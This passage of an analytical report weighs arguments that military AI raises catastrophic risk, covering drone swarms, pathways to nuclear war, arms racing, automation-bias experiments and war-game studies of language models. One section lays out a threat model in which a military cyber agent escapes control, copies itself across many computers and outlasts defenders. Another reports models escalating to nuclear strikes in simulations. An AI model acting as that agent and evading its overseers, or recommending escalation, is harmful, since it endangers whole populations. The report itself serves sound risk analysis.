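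Swarms that cost $400 per death would not save money for a state that already has nuclear weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites an estimate of $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb. If one killed 200,000 people, as in Aguirre's example of a nuclear strike on San Francisco, it would cost about $25 per death, not counting the aircraft. Swarms would save money mainly for states that have no nuclear programme and would otherwise have to build one.

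The $400 figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. In a comment on Aguirre's post, Kyle Bogosian, who had argued against a ban in 2017, objected that $100 drones fly only about 100 metres. Drones that fly a few kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. A swarm leaving a single shipping container at 20 kilometres an hour would take half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away, and by then most of them would have received a warning on their phones and gone indoors. If each drone costs $1,000 and only one in 20 kills anyone, the cost per death rises to $40,000, and a million deaths cost $40 billion, about three times what the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026.

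Aguirre replied that this assumes drones will hardly improve and that governments will protect every vulnerable place. Bogosian answered that defences would improve too. Neither had evidence about whether drones or defences would improve faster.

Maas and colleagues doubt that anyone could make enough drones in the near term. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Annual sales of consumer drones were about five million, so a catastrophic swarm might be possible if that whole industry switched to weapons. The objection is much weaker now that Russia and Ukraine have both used attack drones in large numbers. If Congress approved the $39.2 billion request for Drone Dominance and the Pentagon spent half of it on drones at $5,000 each, it would have almost four million. Many would need a pilot and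 most would be for use against soldiers and vehicles, but building two million drones no longer looks impossible.

The weakest step in the argument about drone swarms is now motive. Terrorists might want to kill a million civilians, but they could hardly build and launch millions of drones unnoticed. A state with the necessary factories would usually have other ways to threaten its enemies, and it would need a reason to massacre people in several regions. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, though they leave some cases open, including swarms that spread chemical or biological agents and genocide by a government against its own people. Genocide is perhaps the most plausible of these, because the attacker would control the territory and face little defence, but it would probably fall outside their definition of a global catastrophe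 because the deaths would be in one region.

### Six ways AI could lead to nuclear war

With nuclear weapons, the final step needs little argument. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people. The dispute is over whether AI makes such a war more likely. Maas and colleagues borrow four terms from the scholar James Johnson for how a crisis could get there:

- Intentional escalation: a state strikes knowingly because it expects to gain.
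- Inadvertent escalation: a state strikes because its information is wrong.
- Catalytic escalation: a third party provokes a war between two others.
- Accidental escalation: human and machine errors lead to a launch that no properly informed leader ordered.

They then describe six pathways, which differ in where the AI is.

**Software that launches or chooses targets.** A government could let AI order a launch, or pick the targets after a human has ordered one. A false alarm might then start a war before anyone could intervene. The Soviet Union came close to automating launches with a system called Perimeter. Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles almost automatically if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. The argument is weak in assuming that a government would adopt such a system, because few seem to want one now. Senior American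 officials have said that a human will always be involved, and Chinese military AI programmes do not appear to focus on automated launch. Those assurances may not cover software that draws up target lists.

**Pressure on human decisions.** AI may speed up a conventional war so much that leaders feel they must decide quickly whether to use nuclear weapons. A rival's AI could create this pressure even if it doesn't work, as long as leaders believe it does. This would end in catastrophe only if leaders chose to launch instead of waiting. The best objection is that AI could also give leaders more time by speeding up analysis.

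Nuclear forces depend on electricity for command centres, ordinary computers that deliver intelligence, and trucks and aircraft that carry warheads. If AI runs any of these systems, a fault could spread to the nuclear forces or leave commanders without information. To cause a catastrophe, the fault would have to get past the backups, and commanders would then have to mistake it for an attack. Ordinary software can fail in the same way, so AI adds to the danger only if it fails more often or in ways that operators find harder to recognise.

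**False information.** A convincing fake video could suggest that a rival is preparing for war, and a third country might release one to create that impression. The argument is weakest in assuming that leaders would believe the video despite having their own satellites and spies. The public might be easier to fool, and its anger could make it harder for leaders to back down.

**Cyberattacks on command systems.** AI can help hackers find and exploit weaknesses in the networks that control nuclear weapons. An unauthorised launch is the most frightening result, but a misunderstanding seems more likely. Some military networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a country that loses one may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming, even if the attacker only wanted to disrupt its conventional forces. AI also helps defenders, and Maas and colleagues don't claim to know whether attackers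 or defenders will gain more.

**Threats to the other side's missiles.** AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without being used in any nuclear system. It might, for instance, enable cheap underwater drones to follow submarines, and a government that thinks it can find all of its rival's weapons may be tempted to strike first. A deliberate first strike is unlikely, because the government would have to be confident of destroying nearly all of those weapons at once, and a few survivors could destroy its cities. An early launch by a frightened rival is harder to dismiss, since drones circling near its missile bases could alarm it even if they were only watching.

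The arguments about pressure on decisions and threats to missiles seem the most plausible of the six. Neither requires a malfunction, a successful hack or a government giving up control over launch, and the two dangers can reinforce each other.

### A false alarm in a crisis

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are close to war. A plans to launch its land-based missiles before B's warheads can destroy them. All the numbers here are invented, though a flight time of 25 minutes is realistic. A's sensors need two minutes to detect a launch, its analysts need nine to assess it, and an order takes four to reach the missile crews:

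time to decide = 25 − 2 − 9 − 4 = 10 minutes

If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, A's president has 18 minutes to decide. Faster warning makes the crisis safer, as optimists about military AI would expect.

But B also has AI. Its autonomous drones patrol near A's missile bases and could destroy the launchers 12 minutes after turning towards them. A's president now has 12 − 2 − 1 − 4 = 5 minutes. A can't go back to human analysts, because they would need nine minutes, which is more than it has. Both sides know that A now depends on its software.

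Then the software reports an attack. Suppose that it detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without one. If the chance of a real attack on any given day of the crisis is one in 1,000, the chance that this alarm is real is:

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 9 per cent

Ten out of eleven such alarms would be false. If a separate radar with the same error rates also reported an attack, the probability that the attack was real would rise to 91 per cent. But the radar check takes four of the five minutes. An officer with automation bias sees software that is right 99 per cent of the time, skips the check, and tells the president that the attack is almost certain. The check would also be much less useful if engineers had trained both systems on the same data, because both could then make the same mistake.

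The Global Challenges Foundation describes this danger, warning that leaders may authorise a response before they fully understand the situation. The doubtful step is the president's decision to launch on an unconfirmed warning. False alarms during the Cold War never led anyone to do so. A country whose missiles can survive an attack can also wait for confirmation. Britain, for example, relies entirely on missiles carried by submarines, and the submarines are hard to find. The danger is therefore greatest for countries that have vulnerable missiles and plan to launch them on warning.

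### More wars, and wars between machines

Military AI could also lead to war by making governments more willing to fight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a government that sends machines instead of soldiers will lose fewer lives and so face less opposition at home. A strong country would find it easier to invade a weak one. Two strong countries would be more likely to risk small clashes, any of which could grow into a major war. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons obey the laws of war and harm no more civilians than human soldiers do. Better engineering would not solve the problem, because more capable weapons would let a government risk even fewer soldiers.

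The main reply comes from Bogosian (posting as kbog, 2019), whose *On AI weapons* calculates how much more frequent wars would have to become before replacing soldiers with machines increased total deaths. If machines replace every soldier and civilians make up a share c of the dead, deaths in each war fall to c times what they were, so total deaths rise only if wars become more than 1 ÷ c times as frequent. The number of wars would have to more than double if half the dead are civilians, or rise by more than a third if three quarters are. Bogosian thinks such increases unlikely, because governments have many reasons besides their own casualties to avoid war.

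Bogosian's calculation depends heavily on the assumption that both sides use machines, as his own figures for the Iraq War show. He lists 4,800 deaths among the American-led coalition, 35,000 among Iraqi fighters and 100,000 among civilians. Replacing only the coalition's soldiers with machines would have prevented 3.4 per cent of these deaths, and an increase of less than 4 per cent in the number of similar wars would cancel that out. The calculation works worst for invasions of weak countries by strong ones, which are the wars that best fit Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument.

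Neither calculation gets close to a global catastrophe unless a small war grows into a large one. Autonomous forces might cause this escalation by accident. As Aguirre explains, a commander wants a weapon that behaves predictably, but an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Designers therefore have a reason to make weapons less predictable and faster. When two such forces meet, each may react to the other in ways that neither side's engineers foresaw, before any human can stop them. A comment on Bogosian's 2017 post compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped drive the American stock market down nearly 10 per cent within minutes.

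*On AI weapons* uses the comparison with flash crashes to argue that most sudden firefights between machines wouldn't cause wars, just as most flash crashes don't cause recessions. A country can accept money for a lost drone more easily than for dead soldiers. Fast defences may also discourage a surprise attack. These are good reasons to think that the weak step in the argument for catastrophe is the one from a skirmish to a war, since somebody has to decide to keep fighting after the first exchange.

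But the market recovered partly because exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once, and no one can halt two armies that way. Losing machines can also matter more than losing soldiers. If a country's radars stop working in the first few minutes of a conflict, its leaders may fear that they are about to lose the means to defend themselves, even if nobody has died.

### Cyber agents that copy themselves

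Software that escapes human control doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition as a drone does, and on this difference Dubber and Lazar build their case that military cyber agents are a catastrophic risk. The steps are as follows:

1. A state builds an AI agent that can attack power, water and fuel supplies by itself. It may want a way to coerce its rivals, or a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate if an enemy destroyed its government.
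2. Fear of falling behind leads the state to deploy the agent before testing it properly, and it loses control.
3. The agent copies itself to computers in many countries and spreads parts of its model among them.
4. Defenders remove some copies, but others survive and replace them.
5. The agent attacks the infrastructure that modern life depends on.

Copying is the decisive step, because an agent on a single machine is easy to switch off. Dubber and Lazar assess technical feasibility using a model by the arms company Lockheed Martin, which divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information to doing the damage. They found that by June 2025, AI tools could carry out the first six stages with little or no help. They thought AI was weakest at making independent decisions in the last stage, where an agent has to pursue its goal inside an unfamiliar network. AI agents have become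 much better at long tasks since then, so this objection is weaker than it was.

They answer three other objections. The first is that an autonomous agent would break down in unfamiliar conditions. But computers exchange data in standard formats, which makes a network easier for software to understand than a battlefield, and two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. The second is that defenders might notice the huge files a large model has to copy. But thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected promptly, and an agent could leave small programs on most machines and install its full model only where it found enough computing power. The third is that states could agree to a ban, but inspectors would struggle to verify one, and stolen code spreads more easily than uranium.

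Dubber and Lazar concede that an AI model split among distant computers would run slowly, though they call this an engineering problem. They say much less about how the last step would kill people. The $14 billion figure measures financial losses. For a million people to die, power or water would have to fail across several regions for long enough that hospitals, food supplies and sanitation broke down. Repair crews would work against the agent throughout, and many systems can run under manual control. The claim is well supported as a warning of severe economic damage, but the case for mass death still lacks an estimate of how long the outages would last and how many people they would kill.

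### Racing and the safety of advanced AI

The argument with the longest causal chain involves AI that doesn't exist yet. Rival governments come to see AI as decisive in war, and each cuts back on testing for fear that the other will develop it first. The habits and suspicions of that race then carry over to the development of artificial general intelligence, which somebody builds without being able to control it. Aguirre hopes a treaty on autonomous weapons would teach rival states to avoid this race. Even Bogosian accepts part of the argument, granting in *On AI weapons* that an arms race would probably increase the risk from advanced AI that doesn't share human goals.

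Autonomous weapons seem unlikely to do much to drive such a race. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, needs a small computing module rated at 100 trillion operations a second. When they wrote, American export controls applied to chips rated at 4,800 trillion or more, 48 times as much. Developers of the most advanced models need many thousands of such chips, so two countries could compete fiercely over drones without coming any closer to general intelligence. Decision-support systems are more closely linked to advanced AI, because some of them use large language models. The Pentagon has requested $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", mostly computing infrastructure, which would connect military competition to advanced AI far more directly than a drone programme does.

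Bogosian objects that companies are already racing for commercial reasons, so removing the military motive would change little. He also expects armies to insist on high reliability standards, which civilian developers could then adopt. The Pentagon halved its test office in 2025, which makes that harder to believe. His point about companies is more persuasive, though a government that believes it is in a race can also suppress safety rules that would slow those companies down.

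### The sceptical case

CNAS's *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015) made an optimistic case before most of these warnings appeared. It replied to an open letter by several thousand researchers and public figures, arguing that machines don't suffer from fatigue or combat stress and could follow a commander's orders more exactly than soldiers do. Designers could also reduce civilian deaths by restricting the machines to certain areas or periods, or to attacking only military hardware. These benefits depend on strict testing and human control, which CNAS asks governments to guarantee.

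Better information could also calm a crisis. A government that can see that its rival's missiles are still in their garages has less reason to fear an attack. But sensors good enough to reassure a government may also show it where to aim. Whether they calm a crisis depends on what each side thinks the other intends to do with them.

Bogosian's *On AI weapons* is the most thorough sceptical account. He finds autonomous weapons more likely to do good than harm, though with enough uncertainty that a reader could reasonably stay neutral, and concludes that campaigning against them is not worth the effort. He thinks the problem of escalation will probably get worse, but by less than critics fear. His case rests on the lives that machines would save in ordinary wars, not on a claim that AI will make great-power war less likely overall.

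Suppose that military AI raises the chance of nuclear war over the next three decades from p to p + d. The increase cancels out the benefit when:

d = lives saved in ordinary wars ÷ deaths in a nuclear war

In his exchange with Aguirre, Bogosian started from 87,000 deaths a year in conflicts involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of these, it would save about 650,000 lives in 30 years. Aguirre expects a large nuclear war to kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. If such a war killed four billion, automation would cost as many expected lives as it saved if it added a one-in-6,000 chance of nuclear war. The toll could be much lower, because scientists disagree about how badly smoke from burning cities would damage harvests. If the war killed 100 million, the added chance would have to be about one in 150 to cancel the lives saved.

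Bogosian acknowledged during the exchange that the risk of nuclear escalation seemed much more important than some of the direct effects. The size of d remained in dispute, and it cannot be estimated from casualty figures for ordinary wars.

Bogosian also thinks that critics worry about the wrong danger and neglect the question of who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, and in 2018 some helped revolutions in Sudan and Armenia by abandoning the government, but machines might obey any order. Bogosian is unsure whether greater security for governments would be good or bad on balance, but he considers extreme autocracy a serious possibility. Maas and colleagues also list mass repression among the cases that need more research, so a sceptic and a group of catastrophe researchers have independently noticed the same gap.

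### How much nuclear risk belongs to military AI

If a swarm or a cyber agent killed a million people, nearly all of the harm would be due to military AI. Nuclear war could happen without any AI, so only the increase in its probability is due to military AI. An author who describes the full horror of a nuclear war and presents it as the risk from military AI is also counting the risk that would exist without military AI.

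The right comparison for d is also between military AI and whatever armed forces would use instead, because military AI causes only the difference between their effects. Governments that gave up autonomous weapons would not go back to sending only soldiers. Bogosian noted in 2017 that remote-controlled vehicles would keep soldiers out of danger just as well, so they would make wars equally easy to start. Very fast missiles shorten warning times with or without AI. Some uses of military AI may even make d smaller, as faster warning did for country A before B deployed its drones.

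AI and nuclear policy can also both be causes of the same war. The table gives invented probabilities of nuclear war over some period, with and without military AI and with and without plans to launch on warning.

| | Without military AI | With military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles ready to launch on warning | 10% | 11% |
| No plans to launch on warning | 4% | 4.1% |

With missiles ready to launch, military AI raises the risk from 10 to 11 per cent. Giving up all military AI would undo that increase. Ending launch on warning would reduce the risk from 11 to 4.1 per cent, and the increase from AI would shrink from 1 percentage point to 0.1 without any change to the AI. The other 0.9 points depend on both AI and launch on warning, so an expert on AI and an expert on nuclear weapons could each attribute them to their own field, and adding the two experts' figures together would count those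 points twice.

Most of the conditions that Maas and colleagues list as affecting the danger from AI and nuclear weapons concern nuclear policy or general security. They include how quickly a country plans to launch, how old its command systems are, how well it protects them from hackers, and whether it talks to its rivals. Only the readiness to deploy AI too early is specifically about AI. AI still matters, because raising the probability of a war that would kill a billion people by even one percentage point adds ten million expected deaths. A measure on AI may also be more useful than one on nuclear policy if a government refuses to change its nuclear plans but agrees to keep drones away from its rival's missile bases.

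The confidence-building measures that Ruhl recommends often reduce both parts of the probability. A hotline that lets two presidents discuss an alarm would help whether the alarm came from an AI system or a faulty computer chip. A donor who credits the hotline only with lowering d will undervalue it, but counting all of its benefits as a reduction in the risk from military AI would overstate how much of the nuclear danger AI creates.

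## Experiments and records of use

Experiments can test two steps in the arguments about nuclear war: whether people accept bad advice from a machine, and whether AI models recommend escalation in a crisis. Recent wars provide some evidence of how armed forces use AI, though most of it comes from press reports or from people with a stake in how it is presented.

### People who take advice from machines

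Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Respondents had to identify aircraft in pictures as their own side's or the enemy's. They did five practice rounds, then ten real ones in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the advice as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

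People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The estimate for people with the most background is uncertain, because few respondents knew much about AI and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily automation bias, because following good advice is not a mistake.

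Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to measuring the bias itself. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, skill and views of AI.

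The civilians had some reason to listen to an adviser, because they got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, close to what they would get by guessing between two options. The cadets got 77 per cent right. Adjusting for skill doesn't remove the gap between the groups, so something else probably helped the cadets, perhaps their training.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds, but that figure is probably far too high. It would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, about 519 easier rounds should have included AI advice. They count 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as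 having rejected the advice.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Trusting such a description is sensible if it is accurate, but it becomes dangerous if an army fields software with little independent testing.

The results are encouraging, but they come from students who earned a small amount of course credit for identifying pictures. The researchers tentatively attribute the results to training at West Point, where one of the three works. The experiment also could not measure the opposite error, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. It was too short to create the conditions in which automation bias is worst. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these mistakes with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An officer who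 has watched a warning system work well for years may trust it more than a cadet trusts an unfamiliar program after ten rounds.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have had AI models make the decisions instead of people. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and the team scored the actions by severity. All five models escalated, most of them even in a scenario that began without a conflict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers.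 Developers have long since replaced all five models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Models often used nuclear weapons in the games that Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran two years later. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely resembling the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne also gave each a score, with actual use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons starting at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

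At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, which is 20 out of 21. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the simulation's random accidents pushed its action to the top of the scale. Eight of the options involved a concession or surrender, and no model ever chose one. (The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for something milder, games in which both sides made nuclear threats or raised their alert levels.)

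Deadlines seem to have greatly affected how GPT-5.2 played. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. If the effect is real, a model could pass a safety test with no time limit and still behave very differently under a deadline.

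The rules of the game may explain much of the violence. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count in the victory conditions. The models also read profiles of the two leaders, which described one as unpredictable and willing to take high risks. A player that held back was likely to lose, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models.

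Payne had found almost no escalation a year earlier, in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025). In that study, the models made single decisions in diplomatic and military scenarios, choosing whether to negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. In the three English-language scenarios, they escalated once in more than 700 decisions.

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that the set-up matters at least as much as the model. In one of them, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching always won. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in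 Japanese. In the same military situation, adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93 per cent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with written scenarios instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the models recommended one of a few fixed options. The team asked every question five times and collected 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. One of the eight was GPT-5.2, which had launched almost every time in Touchent's study and used nuclear weapons in most of its games in Payne's. A figure for how often AI models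 choose nuclear weapons therefore means very little without a description of the test.

Some members of Jensen's team work at Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues said was developing military decision systems for the US government. The company has an interest in how safe such models look, but the team published its scenarios and answers, so outsiders can check them.

The least reassuring result is that the models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asked once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. A nuclear threat or strike appeared in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent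 of those for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies.

Only one of these studies compares models with human players. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play out a US-China crisis near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams. The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

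The results of this study are more mixed than Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than people. In the first half of the game, all three models were more likely than the experts to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon to pick targets. The simulated players behaved much the same whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which makes these models a poor substitute for human players.

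| Study | Models and scale | Set-up | Use of nuclear weapons | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models, 14 turns per simulation | Eight countries interact | Rare | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 3 models, 80 simulated games per configuration | US-China crisis with no best action | Not an option | 214 experts |
| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | Territory goes to the side that escalates further | 95 per cent of games | None |
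| Touchent | 9 models, 3,240 single decisions in the main test | Launching always wins | 0 to 100 per cent of runs | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, 380,560 answers on four nuclear topics | Advice from fixed options | Under 2 per cent of escalation answers | None |

It is hard to make the stakes feel real in such tests. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. But there is nothing wrong with launching an imaginary missile to win a board game, and human players do it too. Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions would have real consequences. Neither approach can show how a model would behave inside a military system, with different instructions, real intelligence reports and officers questioning its answers.

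There is no evidence that any government has given a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of that decision. The experiments are more relevant to the use of models as advisers. Multiplying the share of a model's recommendations that are bad by the share of people who accept bad advice would give a meaningless result, because the cadets could check the shape of a wing against a guide, whereas a president can't look up whether a nuclear threat will make the other side back down.

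### Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

Founders Pledge claimed in 2026 that much of what it had warned about four years earlier was now happening in these three wars. Other sources support some of this, though usually in a weaker form.

In Gaza, Israel used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues treat this as established. Founders Pledge says an AI-enabled "mass assassination factory" let the Israeli military find and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before. Verifying that figure would require the army's records of how long it took to find and approve targets with and without the software. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how many of the targets were mistakes.

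Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on each strike were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept before a strike. If so, training operators to resist automation bias would not have prevented many of the resulting deaths, because the operators were following the rules they had been given. One newspaper investigation can't settle whether the cause was automation bias or the commanders' rules. But a commander who knowingly accepts a high error rate has made a policy choice, and better software may only allow more strikes at the same error rate.

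The evidence from Iran is thinner. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command "reportedly" used the Maven Smart System extensively in 2026, and that information reached senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. They call such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Their source is a Bloomberg article from March 2026. This is good evidence that the military relied on AI, but weaker evidence of how much difference the AI made, since a large air force can hit thousands of targets without it.

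Kahn and colleagues also repeat an older claim that Maven made accurate targeting 100 times faster for an American army corps. In the same sentence, they report that 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100, the figure may describe a saving in staff rather than a gain in speed.

Founders Pledge suggests that its prediction of "catastrophically fast" decisions "may already" have come true in Iran. The reports support the claim that decisions were fast. To support the claim that the speed was catastrophic, someone would have to identify strikes that went wrong and show that slower decisions would have prevented the mistakes.

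Ukrainian forces use decision-support systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Much of the talk about autonomous drones in Ukraine concerns terminal guidance, in which a pilot picks a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming might cut the radio link. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon system only if the software can also choose a different target or find its own.

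Founders Pledge blurs this distinction when it calls "slaughterbots" a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields. It also mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires. If the software picks the face, the drone would be an autonomous weapon, but early wartime reports may be propaganda or describe a prototype. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War titled "The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet", though drones may have changed a lot in the year that followed. The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 is a better-described case of software finding its own target.

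Founders Pledge also estimates that killing a Russian soldier with a drone costs around $1,000, and compares this with Aguirre's estimate of $400 per death for autonomous swarms. If a drone costs $500, the $1,000 figure implies one death for every two drones, even before counting the cost of pilots and launch crews. That rate seems high for a battlefield full of jammers and nets. The two estimates are also for different kinds of weapon, since Aguirre's drones need no pilots.

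### Older failures and near misses

The best-documented failures predate today's AI. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe them as a chain of human and machine errors. The system's automated tracking failed, as did the equipment that should tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Crews routinely left the system on its automatic settings, so nobody corrected the mistake in time. Investigators later reconstructed this sequence, but nobody has publicly done the same for a strike that relied on Lavender or Maven.

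Rejecting correct information from a machine can be worse than trusting a machine that is wrong. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information. A rule requiring crews always to overrule the machine might have saved lives in 2003, but it would have led to deaths in 1988.

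A near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone dies. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a launch of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The incident shows that the warning system could fail badly and that a human could catch the failure, but not how many other officers would have done the same.

Nor do many such escapes prove that the system is safe. Suppose a country has had n serious false alarms, none of which led to a launch, and that each carried the same chance p of ending in one. The highest value of p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a lucky record is the solution to:

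(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p could be as high as 26 per cent with ten alarms, or 3 per cent with 100. The true risk may be close to zero, but the record alone can't establish that. Most of the known alarms happened before armed forces used modern AI, so they don't show how much AI has changed the risk.

Experiments and wartime records support parts of the case for concern. People sometimes follow a machine's mistaken advice, some models recommend nuclear threats, and automated weapons have killed people their operators did not mean to kill. This evidence does not measure the rate of catastrophe, and more of the same experiments would not either.

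### How few experiments there are

In May 2026, nine years after the Pentagon set up Project Maven, Kahn and colleagues published what they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Researchers have an incentive to claim they were first, and armed forces may have run secret tests. Even so, the subject seems under-studied, because even a handful of earlier studies would be very few for a problem that officials have discussed for years.

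It fits the war games with language models less well. Three of the five studies in the table appeared in 2026, and they are cheap to run. Touchent, working alone, needed only one request to a model for each decision. Experiments with people are much harder. Lamparth and colleagues had to recruit 214 experts and organise them into teams. As a result, there is more and more data on how models act alone, though no government plans to let them do so in a nuclear crisis, and very little on what officers do with a model's advice.

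None of these studies compared serving officers who received real advice from a model during a simulated crisis, some of it wrong, with officers who had no model. The cadets judged aircraft, and the security experts never saw what the language models recommended. Such a comparison would not measure the chance of war, but it could show whether officers catch the kind of unstable advice that Jensen and colleagues found, and whether they still catch it when they have five minutes to decide.

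## Forecasts and expert surveys of the size of the risk

To get a probability for an event that has never happened, researchers usually ask people to estimate it. In judgemental forecasting, each participant studies a precisely worded question, gives a probability and writes down their reasons. The organisers then combine the answers, often by taking the median, so that a few extreme ones don't dominate.

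*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey of experts on nuclear war. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. That is ten times the death toll that Maas and colleagues require for a global catastrophe. The median estimate was 5 per cent among 110 experts on nuclear policy, 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments), and 10 per cent among a separate sample of 401 members of the public.

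Estimates varied a lot around the medians. A quarter of the experts put the risk at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5 per cent or more. For the superforecasters, the same cut-offs were 0.15 and 2.3 per cent.

### How the survey worked

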